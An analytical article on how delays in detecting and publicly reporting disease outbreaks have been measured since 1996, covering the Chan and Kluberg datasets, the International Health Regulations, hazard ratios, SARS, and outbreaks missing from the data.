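# Delays in reporting disease outbreaks: what has been measured across countries, regimes and decades

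## What counts as a reporting delay

A reporting delay is the time between the start of a disease outbreak and when the people who could act on it, or the public, learn of it. Days or weeks after the first patient falls ill, a doctor, laboratory or health office recognises that something is unusual. Officials inform their ministry and perhaps the World Health Organization (WHO), and sooner or later the news becomes public. The infection keeps spreading in the meantime. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) describes how, in Guinea in 2014, doctors did not at first diagnose the patients who had Ebola. The government took several months to recognise and announce the outbreak, and the virus reached Conakry, the capital, before control measures began.

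Researchers began measuring these delays across many countries at once only fairly recently. Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, dated the steps of 281 outbreaks that began between 1996 and 2009, and Kluberg and colleagues used the same definitions to add 66 more from the years up to 2014. Smolinski, Crawley and Olsen, in *Finding Outbreaks Faster*, still thought that governments lacked simple, comparable measures of their own speed, and proposed that each country track how quickly it detects, reports, confirms, responds to and publicly announces its outbreaks. These measures cover different delays, so the same outbreak can look fast on one and very slow on another.

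### The dates and how researchers fix them

Onset is the date of the first known symptom, hospital stay or medical visit in an outbreak. Investigators usually establish it afterwards by tracing patients back, so the date can change if they find an earlier patient. For COVID-19, Broberg (2020), in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, could date the first human infection no more precisely than November or December 2019. The WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December, so the delay could have been up to two months.

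Detection occurs when a health worker, a laboratory or an authority first recognizes that an outbreak is under way. Notification is the report of a detected outbreak to the authority responsible for acting on it, whether a national ministry or the WHO. Public communication is the first public statement about the outbreak, from any source.

The detection delay runs from an outbreak's onset to its detection, and the communication delay runs from onset to public communication. The detection-to-publication interval is the time between detection and public communication, when someone already knows about the outbreak. Some of that time goes to honest checking, but Kluberg and colleagues point out that publication also depends on whether officials grasp how serious the outbreak is, are willing to disclose it, and believe that announcing it will help control it.

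Nobody records all these dates in one place, so Kluberg and colleagues gathered every dated event they could find for each outbreak. For each milestone, they used the earliest event on a fixed list of qualifying events, which the table shows.

| Recorded event | Onset | Detection | Public communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symptoms | yes | | |
| Hospital stay or medical visit | yes | yes | |
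| Laboratory confirmation, preliminary or final | | yes | |
| Notification of the WHO | | yes | |
| Announcement by a local authority or medical professional | | yes | yes |
| Declaration of an epidemic, or an alert | | yes | yes |
| Report on ProMED, GPHIN or HealthMap | | yes | yes |
| WHO report | | yes | yes |
| Earlier announcement mentioned in a later report | | yes | yes |

Any event that can date public communication can also date detection, so detection never comes after publication in these data. Where the researchers found no separate record of detection, they used the date of the first public report for both, which makes the interval zero even if a ministry had withheld the news for a month. Kluberg and colleagues say that many onset and detection dates were missing and that their estimates probably overstate the delays. But a missing detection date leads them to understate the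 delay between detection and publication.

The medical visit is also a problem because it can date both onset and detection, even though the doctor may suspect nothing. Saudi Arabia first announced Middle East respiratory syndrome about three months after the first patient with symptoms had sought care, because there was no definitive laboratory diagnosis. If the visit counts as detection, the outbreak is treated as known for those three months, although nobody knew about it in the ordinary sense. Such cases may do little harm to a trend across hundreds of outbreaks, but they make the coded dates a poor guide to who knew what in a single outbreak.

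Another milestone is WHO verification, when the organisation confirms an outbreak. This generally requires a laboratory result and the consent of the national authorities. Kluberg and colleagues approximated the verification date with the date of the first report in Disease Outbreak News, the WHO's public record of outbreaks since 1996. The public version of Chan and colleagues' dataset lists the same date as the "WHO report date".

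Disease Outbreak News also supplies the list of outbreaks from which these studies start. Cash and Narasimhan (2000), in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, described it as a page of confirmed outbreaks, distilled from the hundreds of postings that appear around the world each day, with the aim of checking rumours before passing them on. The other three names in the table are informal sources, meaning channels that do not depend on a government's say-so:

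- ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, is a mailing list that began in 1994. Expert moderators post reports from local observers, the media and officials, and need no official clearance to do so.
- GPHIN, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, belongs to the Public Health Agency of Canada. It collects and sorts online news about health hazards in nine languages and emails alerts to its users.
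- HealthMap is a largely automated system that sorts official and informal reports by disease and place, in fifteen languages.

Kluberg and colleagues searched the wider web and the medical literature for missing onset and detection dates, but not for earlier public statements. A local radio bulletin would therefore not count as public communication in their data if none of their sources picked it up and no later report mentioned it.

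### One outbreak, several delays

The reporting delay for severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia that killed 916 people worldwide, depends greatly on which dates are used to measure it. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong Province, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. On 27 November, GPHIN picked up signs of an unusual respiratory illness there and informed the WHO, among others, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. A post on ProMED followed on 10 February 2003. China reported the outbreak on 11 February, by which time more than 300 people had caught the disease, and the WHO published a report the same day. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March.

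| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | GPHIN alert | 11 |
| Onset | ProMED post | 86 |
| Onset | China's report | 87 |
| Onset | WHO global alert | 116 |
| GPHIN alert | China's report | 76 |
| ProMED post | China's report | 1 |

All six figures are correct, and writers on SARS have used different ones. Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?*, date the first reports to three months after the outbreak began. Kluberg and colleagues date them to more than two months after the discovery of the first cases. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, states that global recognition of SARS was delayed "for weeks" despite some awareness in China.

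The GPHIN alert is the hard one to classify. The milestone table counts a GPHIN source as public communication, so a strict reading would give SARS a communication delay of 11 days, which is absurd as a description of what the world knew in November 2002. Kluberg and colleagues evidently did not read it that way, since they place the first reports in 2003. There is still a case for the earlier date, because GPHIN works from published news and something about the illness was probably in print by then. But its alerts went to public health agencies and other users, not to the general public. November is the better date for when information existed outside the hospitals, and February for when people elsewhere could have protected themselves.

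The one-day gap at the bottom of the table is a separate measure, the "timeliness gap" between official and unofficial reports of the same event. Tsai and colleagues matched 322 WHO reports on avian influenza and H1N1 influenza, from 2003 to mid-2009, with ProMED posts on the same events and subtracted one date from the other. ProMED was ahead by 4.09 days on average, but for individual events it ranged from 37 days behind to 54 days ahead. The measure does not include the date of onset, so an outbreak that goes unreported in both channels for three months and then appears in both on the same day has a gap of zero. Tsai and colleagues accept that a shrinking gap does not show that anyone learns of outbreaks sooner.

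### Who must tell whom

China broke no deadline over SARS under the treaty law of the time. The International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty that obliges states to notify the WHO of serious health events, go back to a conference on cholera in 1851 and took their present name in 1969. The 1969 version at first covered six diseases and later only cholera, plague and yellow fever. States had 24 hours to notify the WHO of an outbreak of one of these diseases and did not have to report any others. Baker and Fidler (2006) explain in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* that the old rules also did not let the WHO use information from anyone but governments. In practice, the WHO already used other sources. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) was the first to pick up 56 percent of the 578 outbreaks that the WHO verified between July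 1998 and August 2001.

SARS sped up a revision of the regulations that had been in progress since 1995. The WHO's member states adopted the new regulations at the World Health Assembly in May 2005, and the regulations came into force on 15 June 2007. They replace the short list with a general category. A state must notify the WHO of any event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international ...". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response.

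Baker and Fidler set out the sequence. Local and intermediate health offices must be able to report upwards immediately. The national authorities then have 48 hours to assess the event, using a decision chart whose criteria include how serious the effects are and how likely the disease is to cross borders. If the event qualifies, the state must notify the WHO through its designated office within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox, poliomyelitis, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS always requires notice. If the WHO hears of an event from another source and asks the state about it, the state has 24 hours to reply. British investigators tried a draft of the chart on 30 events from the 2003 surveillance bulletin for England and Wales and found that 12 would have required a report.

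These deadlines add up to three days and cover only a small part of the delays defined above. They start when the national authorities have something to assess. A country whose clinics miss an outbreak for two months can still meet every deadline, though it may be failing in its separate duty to maintain adequate surveillance. Baker and Fidler expected the speed of reporting to depend more on local and regional offices than on the final step from the national government to the WHO. The deadlines also cover only what a state tells the WHO, so a state can meet them without telling its own citizens anything, although the WHO can in some circumstances publish the information without the state's consent.

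As of 2026, not all states are bound by the same version of the International Health Regulations. The World Health Assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. They did not change the 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines. Resolve to Save Lives, in *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO’s International Health Regulations*, describes the amendments as an attempt to remove common barriers such as weak cooperation between sectors and limited access to information systems.

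Most states had ten months to reject the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, but those that had rejected an earlier set, from 2022, had eighteen, as Nass (2026) explains in *Yesterday New Zealand rejected the WHO's International Health Regulations Amendments of 2024*. New Zealand used the longer period and gave notice on 16 March 2026. Barnett, in *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, counts twelve rejecting states, among them the United States, Argentina and Italy, though the number may not be final because a state can withdraw a rejection. The United States and Argentina left the WHO in January and March 2026, and the previous version of the regulations still applies to the other rejecting states. Canada's governor general has authorised the foreign minister to accept the amendments, according to Rebel News in *Canada's governor general quietly locks the country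 into the WHO's expanded pandemic powers* (2025). All three sources oppose the amendments.

### Medians and hazard ratios

Most delays last days or weeks, but a few last many months and none can be shorter than zero, so the distribution is lopsided. Kluberg and colleagues treated detection delays above 102 days and communication delays above 117 days as extreme. The mean is a bad summary of such a distribution. If five outbreaks go undetected for 5, 12, 20, 31 and 400 days, the mean is about 94 days, which is not close to any of them. The median, the value with as many outbreaks below it as above, is 20 days, and it would still be 20 if the longest delay were 100 days.

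For the 347 outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, the median time from onset was 20 days to detection, 32 to public communication, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to the first WHO report. Subtracting one median from another does not necessarily give the median interval between the two events. Suppose three outbreaks were detected on days 1, 20 and 30 and made public on days 32, 22 and 33. The medians are again 20 and 32, which are 12 days apart, but the intervals are 31, 2 and 3 days, with a median of 3. To measure how long outbreaks stay unpublished after detection, a researcher has to compute the interval for each outbreak first.

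Most of these studies use a hazard ratio to compare periods or groups of countries. The hazard is the chance that an outbreak not yet detected will be detected that day. A hazard ratio of 2 means that this daily chance is twice as high in the first group as in the second. The same calculation works for delays in publication. A ratio above 1 therefore means shorter delays in the first group. This can be confusing at first because the event in medical studies is often death, so a high ratio is bad news.

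Kluberg and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.84 for detection after June 2007, when the revised regulations took effect, compared with the years before. They mistakenly describe this as an 84 percent reduction in the detection delay. The daily chance of detection rose by 84 percent, and the delay fell by much less.

A hazard ratio is simple to convert into a change in the median delay if the daily chance of detection stays constant throughout the wait, which makes the waiting times exponential. With a hazard of λ per day, the share of outbreaks still undetected after t days is e^(−λt). This share falls to one half at t = ln 2 / λ, the median delay. Multiplying λ by 1.84 therefore divides the median by 1.84, a cut of about 46 percent. A median of 20 days would become roughly 11. An 84 percent cut, to about 3 days, would need a hazard ratio of 6.25. The 95 percent confidence interval around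 the estimate, 1.44 to 2.35, corresponds to cuts of between 31 and 57 percent. Mistaking the percentage rise in the hazard for the percentage fall in the delay hardly matters when the ratio is close to 1. The yearly ratio of 1.055 that Kluberg and colleagues report for detection means a fall of 5.2 percent a year, where they write 5.5.

The 46 percent is approximate because it assumes a constant daily chance of detection. Cox regression, the statistical model behind the ratio, requires the ratio between the two groups to stay the same throughout the wait, but not the daily chance to be constant. Without assuming a constant chance, a ratio of 1.84 implies that half of the later outbreaks were detected within the time it had taken to detect about 31 percent of the earlier ones. The number of days saved depends on how the earlier delays were distributed. If outbreaks missed in the first weeks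 become steadily harder to find, as the long tail of delays suggests they may, the cut in the median would be somewhat larger than 46 percent.

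## Whether delays have shortened since the 1990s

Delays in detecting outbreaks shortened between 1996 and 2014, and delays in making them public also shortened, but by less. Most of the improvement came before 2010. The cause is much less clear, and the evidence for the most obvious explanation, the revised International Health Regulations of 2007, is weak.

### The WHO's figures from the late 1990s

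In early 1997 the WHO set up a team to check reports of outbreaks. The team collected unconfirmed reports from the press, e-mail lists, aid organisations and health ministries, and picked out those that might matter beyond one country. It then asked the WHO's regional offices to check them with the national authorities. Every week it e-mailed a confidential list of outbreaks to about 800 subscribers, including health authorities and aid organisations. Disease Outbreak News, which anyone could read, reported only outbreaks that officials had confirmed.

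Grein, Kamara and colleagues (2000), in *Rumors of disease in the global village*, counted 246 outbreaks on the confidential list between July 1997 and July 1999. For the 134 with a known date of onset, the first report reached the team a median of 18 days after onset (range 1 to 215 days). The delay depended heavily on the disease.

| Disease | Median days from onset to the first report at the WHO |
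|---|---|
| Acute haemorrhagic fevers, anthrax, cholera | 13 to 15 |
| Yellow fever, plague | 20 to 35 |
| Acute respiratory syndrome, meningococcal disease | more than 50 |

This order probably arises partly because cholera and haemorrhagic fever are hard to overlook, whereas the first cases of a new respiratory illness look like ordinary pneumonia. Official and unofficial sources were about equally quick. The WHO usually verified a report within a few days of receiving it, and an outbreak appeared on the confidential list a median of 3 days after the first report. The public had to wait for official confirmation. Grein and colleagues defend that wait as a protection against inaccurate news, although only two of the 246 events on the list later proved impossible to substantiate.

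The difference between these 18 days and the median of 32 days to public communication in the later studies doesn't show that delays got longer. Grein and colleagues measured the delay until a report reached the WHO, whether or not the public knew, and they counted some outbreaks that the later researchers would have left out. Measuring a trend requires applying the same definitions to outbreaks from many different years.

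### The trend from 1996 to 2014

Chan and colleagues measured reporting delays for outbreaks covered in Disease Outbreak News from 1996 to 2009. They excluded endemic, seasonal and ongoing diseases, single cases, outbreaks confined to animals, foodborne outbreaks, laboratory accidents, bioterrorism and non-infectious events. That left 398 outbreaks, of which 281 had a usable start date. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, cholera made up 29 percent of the outbreaks, yellow fever 12 percent, and meningitis and avian influenza 9 percent each. Just over half were in Africa.

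The median delay was 23 days to detection and 32 days to public communication. Both delays shortened over time, with hazard ratios of 1.073 a year for detection (95 percent confidence interval 1.038 to 1.110) and 1.062 a year for public communication (1.028 to 1.096). If an outbreak has the same chance of being detected or made public each day, these ratios imply that the median delays shrank by 6.8 and 5.8 percent a year, respectively.

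Two yearly medians are consistent with that assumption. In The Hospitalist's *Outbreak detection gets faster*, one of Chan's co-authors puts the median time to detection at 30 days in 1996 and 14 days in 2008. A yearly ratio of 1.073, compounded over twelve years, would reduce 30 days to about 13, close to the reported 14. However, each median comes from only twenty or so outbreaks and could easily have been several days higher or lower.

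Chan and colleagues also estimated the trend in each WHO region. Detection improved significantly only in the Western Pacific, with a yearly ratio of 1.102. Publication improved significantly there (1.119) and in the Eastern Mediterranean (1.201). These estimates are not very reliable because they come from only a few dozen outbreaks per region. A ratio of 1.201, sustained for thirteen years, would make publication almost eleven times as fast. With five more years of data, the Eastern Mediterranean ratio fell to 1.06.

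Kluberg and colleagues added data for 2010 to 2014, when Disease Outbreak News published 109 reports that were not titled as updates. Of these, 73 met the selection criteria and 66 had a start date, which brought the total to 347 outbreaks. Across all 347, the median delay was 20 days to detection and 32 days to publication. The yearly hazard ratios were 1.055 for detection (1.034 to 1.076) and 1.025 for publication (1.006 to 1.045), so both delays still shortened significantly, but by less per year than Chan and colleagues had found.

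A change of method complicates the comparison, because Kluberg and colleagues searched the web and the medical literature for missing onset and detection dates, and Chan and colleagues had not. Kluberg and colleagues could date the onset of 90 percent of the newer outbreaks, compared with 71 percent of the older ones. The wider search evidently added no older outbreaks to the data, since the total of 347 equals the original 281 plus the 66 newer ones.

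### What the yearly ratios mean in days

Over the 18 years from 1996 to 2014, a yearly ratio of 1.055 compounds to about 2.6 (1.055^18). An undetected outbreak was therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be detected on any given day in 2014 as in 1996. For publication, the yearly ratio of 1.025 compounds to about 1.6 (1.025^18).

Converting these ratios into days requires assuming that the daily chance of an event, such as detection, is constant until it occurs, that this chance rises by the same percentage every year, and that the median for the whole period holds for its midpoint in 2005. The 1996 median is then the overall median multiplied by the square root of the 18-year ratio, and the 2014 median is the overall median divided by that square root. For detection, this gives 20 × 1.62 ≈ 32 days in 1996 and 20 / 1.62 ≈ 12 days in 2014. The table adds laboratory confirmation and the first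 WHO report, for which Kluberg and colleagues also estimated yearly ratios.

| Time from onset to | Yearly ratio | Ratio over 18 years | Implied median, 1996 | Implied median, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.055 | 2.6 | 32 days | 12 days |
| Laboratory confirmation | 1.036 | 1.9 | 49 days | 26 days |
| Public communication | 1.025 | 1.6 | 40 days | 26 days |
| First WHO report | 1.021 | 1.5 | 59 days | 41 days |

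The confidence intervals are wide. Compounded over the period, they range from a factor of 1.8 to 3.7 for detection and from 1.1 to 2.2 for publication. At the lower end, the publication delay would have fallen only from 34 days to 30.

On these assumptions, detection came 20 days sooner at the end of the period, publication 14 days sooner and the WHO's report 18 days sooner, so earlier detection could account for the whole improvement in publication and WHO reporting. Officials and the WHO may have been no quicker in 2014 than in 1996 at reporting outbreaks that had already been detected. This is only a hint, because Kluberg and colleagues do not report the interval from detection to publication. Their wider search also makes the recent intervals look longer, because a missing detection date makes the interval zero.

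Very long delays became rarer too. Before 2007, an average year had 2.5 outbreaks that went undetected for more than 102 days, and afterwards there were none. The number that took more than 117 days to become public fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75. Part of that second drop reflects a smaller dataset, since Disease Outbreak News yielded about 20 usable outbreaks a year up to 2009 and about 13 a year from 2010. But a proportional reduction would have brought 2.4 down only to about 1.6, which leaves about half the drop unexplained. The data include only outbreaks the WHO had reported by the end of 2014, which may explain a little more. An outbreak that began in October 2014 and came to light the following spring is missing, for example, while an equally slow one from 2004 is included.

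### The slowdown after 2010

Kluberg and colleagues conclude that the world made little progress in shortening delays after 2010, and their medians suggest that publication may even have slowed. The median publication delay was 32 days both before and after they added the 66 newer outbreaks, so roughly half of those outbreaks must have taken longer than 32 days to become public. The typical publication delay in 2010–2014 was therefore about the same as the median for 1996–2009. Yet on Chan's trend, the median should have fallen to little more than 20 days by the end of 2009. Either publication became slower again or the trend overstated the earlier improvement.

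The results for detection were better. Adding the newer outbreaks lowered the median delay from 23 to 20 days, so well over half of them must have been detected within 20 days.

Kluberg and colleagues expected delays to shorten more slowly than in the 1990s because there was less room for improvement. This is a reasonable explanation for detection, where the implied median delay is already below two weeks. It is less convincing for publication, where a median delay of about a month leaves ample room for improvement.

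The change of method could explain some of the difference. Medical articles often appear long after the news reports, when investigators have traced the outbreak further back. If the wider search found earlier first patients for the newer outbreaks, the delays for those outbreaks would look longer than under Chan's method. The search for publication dates did not change, so it would not offset this effect. Kluberg and colleagues assume that errors in the dates stayed stable over time, which seems doubtful because they changed how they searched for the first patients.

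### The 2007 regulations

These data are commonly read as showing that the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect on 15 June 2007, shortened delays. Kluberg and colleagues tested this by comparing outbreaks from before and after that date. For detection, the ratio was 1.84, a cut in the delay of about 46 percent. For publication, it was 1.18, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.49, so they could not rule out that the publication delay had stayed the same.

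This pattern would be odd if the treaty had caused it. The treaty's deadlines and the WHO's new freedom to act on unofficial reports should mainly have sped up notification and publication, but the clear improvement was in detection. The time to the first WHO report, the milestone most closely tied to the treaty, improved least of the four in the table above.

The treaty's duty to maintain adequate surveillance could have led to faster detection, but few states met it on time. Braden, Dowell and colleagues (2013), in *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, report that fewer than 20 percent of the 194 states bound by the treaty had the required core capacities by the June 2012 deadline. A country could have improved its surveillance without meeting the full standard, so the low figure does not rule out faster detection.

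The timing also fits poorly with an effect of the regulations. Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with the dividing line in June of each of the other years, and the largest ratio for detection, 2.01, came from 2005, two years before the regulations took effect. Governments may have begun to prepare as soon as the text was adopted in May 2005, which could explain the earlier date. But the estimates for 2005 and 2007 are hard to distinguish because their confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.60 to 2.53 for 2005 and 1.44 to 2.35 for 2007).

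A more basic problem with any such comparison is that a steady improvement produces a before-and-after difference wherever one makes the cut. Suppose that the regulations did nothing and that the daily chance of detection rose by 5.5 percent every year and that of publication by 2.5 percent. If the outbreaks are spread evenly over the 19 calendar years from 1996 to 2014, the average outbreak after the cut began 9.5 years later than the average outbreak before it, whichever year is chosen, because the midpoints of two adjoining periods are always half their combined length apart. The comparison would then give a ratio of roughly 1.055^9.5 ≈ 1.66 for detection and 1.025^9.5 ≈ 1.26 for publication.

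| | Expected from a steady trend alone | Found for June 2007 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.66 | 1.84 | 1.44 to 2.35 |
| Public communication | 1.26 | 1.18 | 0.93 to 1.49 |

Both results are about what one would see if June 2007 had been an ordinary month. They do not prove that the treaty had no effect, because a jump in 2007 would also have raised the yearly ratio used in this calculation. Separating a trend from a jump would require fitting both in the same model, and Kluberg and colleagues fitted them one at a time. Publication showed no clear gain, and until someone fits the combined model, there is no good reason to credit the regulations with the gain in detection.

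### SARS

The SARS epidemic of 2003 is a more plausible cause of an improvement in the middle of the decade. Braden and colleagues list reforms that followed it. China improved its laboratories, its mandatory reporting and the training of its epidemiologists. Canada and the United Kingdom founded new public health agencies, and the United States began to set up regional centres abroad to help other countries detect outbreaks. When Chan's study came out in 2010, TIME also pointed to SARS, the avian influenza that followed it in Asia, and the outbreak response network that the WHO had founded in 2000.

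Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, used Chan's 398 outbreaks to test whether reporting delays were shorter after SARS. They could date both the onset and the first public report for 266 of them, counting an outbreak twice if a government and a nongovernmental source announced it at the same time. They compared outbreaks from before and after the WHO's global alert of 12 March 2003. The median delay fell from 39.5 to 29 days where a government source reported first, and from 29 to 21.5 days where a nongovernmental source did. With region and type of source held constant, the expected delay was 29 percent shorter after the alert (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 42 percent).

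This comparison has the same weakness as the one for 2007. Mondor and colleagues also estimated that delays fell by 6 percent a year for government sources and 4 percent for nongovernmental ones. Over a 14-year study period, the outbreaks before and after any cutoff date are about 7 years apart on average. Seven years of steady decline at those rates would shorten the delay by 25 to 35 percent, so a steady trend could produce the 29 percent reduction that Mondor and colleagues attribute to the period after SARS. The case that SARS shortened delays therefore depends mostly on the reforms known to have followed it. Their timing roughly fits a peak in 2005, unlike that of the regulations, but nobody has measured how many days any of the reforms saved.

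### The internet

The spread of the internet is the obvious candidate to explain a gradual trend, because it was gradual too. Doctors, journalists and officials may have found out about outbreaks sooner, or governments may have announced what they knew more quickly because the news was going to come out anyway.

In 1997–1999, 71 percent of the first reports Grein's team received already came from the media, discussion groups, aid organisations and other unofficial sources. The later shortening of delays must therefore have come from the growth of this kind of surveillance and the spread of connections to places that had none, rather than from its invention.

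Mondor and colleagues found the clearest improvement in outbreaks that governments announced first. If faster informal reporting had driven the trend, one would expect it instead in outbreaks that nongovernmental sources announced first. But the yearly rates of improvement were close, at 6 percent for governments and 4 percent for nongovernmental sources, and the second estimate falls short of statistical significance partly because it rests on 103 outbreaks, against 163 for governments. Mondor and colleagues suggest that governments gained from automated electronic reporting within their own health systems, and perhaps from competition from informal sources, but they had no data to test either idea.

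Progress stalled after 2010 even though social media and online news kept growing quickly, which makes it harder to credit the internet with the earlier improvement. Kluberg and colleagues propose that digital tools brought a one-time gain by collecting news that already existed, and that further progress depends on clinics, laboratories and trust in the health system. This explanation is sensible, but they had too few outbreaks to test it against internet use in each country.

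Some of the apparent improvement may also have come from the internet making announcements easier to find. These studies miss announcements that neither the monitoring systems nor a later report picked up. HealthMap did not exist for the whole period, and a local newspaper was much easier to find from abroad in 2008 than in 1996. If the studies missed more early announcements in the 1990s for this reason, they overestimate the delays in that decade and therefore the improvement since.

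### A changing mix of outbreaks

The worldwide median can fall without any country getting faster if a larger share of outbreaks occurs in places with short delays. The differences between regions are large enough for this to matter. In Chan's data, according to Adhiambo, detection took 30 days on average in Africa and 4 days in the Western Pacific. If those were the medians for two groups of outbreaks, and the daily chance of detection were constant within each, the overall median would be about 21 days with 80 percent of outbreaks in the slower group and about 9 days with 50 percent.

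The regional mix of outbreaks did shift in single years. Kluberg and colleagues note that the Eastern Mediterranean had unusually many outbreaks in 2006, as did the Western Pacific in 2008, and that the Western Pacific had more outbreaks than Africa in 2007. Because the Western Pacific was the fastest region, its surge in 2007 and 2008 would make reporting look faster in any comparison that starts in June 2007. But the regional mix cannot explain the long trend in detection, because detection also got faster within each region, with yearly ratios between 1.04 and 1.08. Mondor and colleagues also found shorter publication delays after 2003 when they held region constant.

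The mix of diseases is a more serious concern because nobody has adjusted for it. Grein's medians ranged from 13 days to more than 50 depending on the disease, and Kluberg and colleagues had too few outbreaks to analyse each disease separately. Their data contain 39 outbreaks of H5 avian influenza, which hardly occurred in people before 2003 apart from a 1997 cluster in Hong Kong. Reports on avian influenza usually give the dates each patient fell ill and went to hospital. Under the coding rules, a hospital stay counts as detection, so the "detection delay" in such an outbreak may be only the few days a sick person waited before seeking care.

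If outbreaks of this kind become much more common after 2003, the rule creates an apparent jump in detection in the middle of the decade but none in publication, the pattern Kluberg and colleagues found. The published figures do not show how much of the 1.84 comes from this. The rule cannot account for all of the improvement, because Africa, where human cases of H5 influenza were rare, had a yearly ratio of 1.05 for detection. Rerunning the regression on the original dataset without the 39 outbreaks would show how much the rule contributed.

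### After 2014

We found no global series of these delays that extends past December 2014. Later measurements cover Africa or single countries, so they cannot show whether delays have shortened worldwide since then.

Existing records offer plenty of material for a longer series. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,789 reports in Disease Outbreak News from 1996 to 2019 and another 242 from 2020 to 2023. *A global dataset of pandemic- and epidemic-prone disease outbreaks* (Torres Munguía, 2026) lists 3,451 outbreaks of 91 diseases up to January 2026. A new study would need the dates of onset, detection and first publication for each outbreak, and finding them would take most of the effort.

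The results of a new study of reporting delays would be hard to compare with the older ones because the WHO has changed what it puts in Disease Outbreak News. Weets and colleagues found that Ebola was the third most common subject before 2020 and the most common from 2020 to 2023, with 17 percent of the entries. Only eight reports in those four years dealt specifically with China, once the most frequent source of influenza reports. The WHO published only nine reports on COVID-19, all in 2020, and moved its updates to separate situation reports. A researcher who extended the older data to the present would be comparing the cholera and yellow fever outbreaks of the 1990s with a very different set of outbreaks, and would have to adjust for disease and region before interpreting the trend.

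## Outbreaks missing from the data

A reporting delay can be measured only if someone eventually reported the outbreak and its onset can be dated. The medians therefore leave out outbreaks that a government conceals permanently or that no doctor recognises. These missing outbreaks probably include a large share of those with long delays, so the medians probably understate the typical delay.

### Missing onset dates

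Chan and colleagues' dataset covers 398 outbreaks from 1996–2009, of which 117 (29 percent) had no known onset date. Mondor and colleagues lost the same number when they compared government and nongovernmental sources. They also dropped 20 reports that they could not find in the ProMED archive and one outbreak recorded as starting after the public heard about it.

The excluded reports did not differ significantly from the retained ones in how often they came from governments (p = 0.315). This gives some reassurance about the comparison between government and other sources, but without the missing dates nobody can check whether the excluded outbreaks became public as quickly as the others. For 17 of the 20 reports missing from ProMED, the date of the WHO's report was available as a substitute, and using it barely changed the results, but a missing onset date has no such substitute.

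The median of 32 days to public communication could be far off because it describes only the 281 dated outbreaks. If all 117 undated ones took longer than the true median, the median for the full 398 would lie at the 71st percentile of the dated ones, or about 57 days if the daily chance of publication is constant. On the same assumption, it would be about 16 days if all 117 were quicker. Neither extreme is realistic, but the true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval of 29 to 38 days that Kluberg and colleagues give for their own median of 32 days, because that interval reflects only chance variation among dated outbreaks.

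The share of outbreaks missing from the data also fell, from 29 percent of the older ones to 10 percent of those from 2010 to 2014. Badly documented outbreaks probably took longer than average to come to light. If so, the newer data include the kind of slow outbreak that the older data leave out, and reporting has improved more than the trend suggests.

### Hidden outbreaks

Concealing outbreaks can shorten a government's measured reporting delay. Suppose a country has ten outbreaks, and news of them takes 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40, 80 and 80 days to come out if nobody suppresses it. The median delay is 20 days. If the government hides the four slowest, the median falls to 10 days. If it later reports all ten, the median rises back to 20 days, even though its reporting has improved.

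| What the government does | Delays in the data | Median | Reported within 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the four slowest outbreaks | 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Reports all ten | 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40, 80, 80 | 20 | 6 |
| Reports all ten, the four slowest in half the time | 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20, 40, 40 | 20 | 8 |

Even a government that stops hiding outbreaks and also halves its longest delays looks twice as slow as before. A hazard ratio would mislead in the same way, because it also compares only the outbreaks in the data. The number of outbreaks reported within 20 days, shown in the last column, is a better measure. It stays at six if the government only stops hiding the others, and rises if the government reports faster. But this count also rises in any year that happens to have more outbreaks, and the true number of outbreaks is unknown.

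The same problem affects comparisons between countries, since a government that hides its slow outbreaks will appear faster than an equally slow neighbour that reports everything. It also affects comparisons of delays before and after 2007. If the revised International Health Regulations led states to report outbreaks they would previously have concealed, the measured delays understate the improvement that followed.

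### Outbreaks that nobody notices

Most missing outbreaks may involve no concealment. In *Estimating undetected Ebola spillovers*, Glennon, Jephcott and colleagues (2019) estimated how often Ebola had passed from animals to people without anyone reporting it. Most Ebola patients infect nobody and a few infect many, so most of these spillovers should die out after a single patient. The researchers simulated outbreaks using three sets of infection data from the West African epidemic of 2013–2016 and compared their sizes with those of the outbreaks reported since 1976. The reported outbreaks included far fewer small ones than the simulations predicted.

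Depending on the dataset, Glennon and colleagues estimated that 17, 26 or 48 percent of Ebola spillovers and small outbreaks had been detected. In the model based on the whole epidemic, an isolated patient had a 2.4 percent chance of detection, while an outbreak of more than ten people was almost certain to be found. These figures are rough, because only 13 reported outbreaks were small enough to use for fitting the model. The conclusion that at least half were missed is more certain, since it held for all three datasets and most plausible assumptions about how Ebola spreads. The researchers think that local clinics treated most of the undetected patients for malaria or an unexplained fever.

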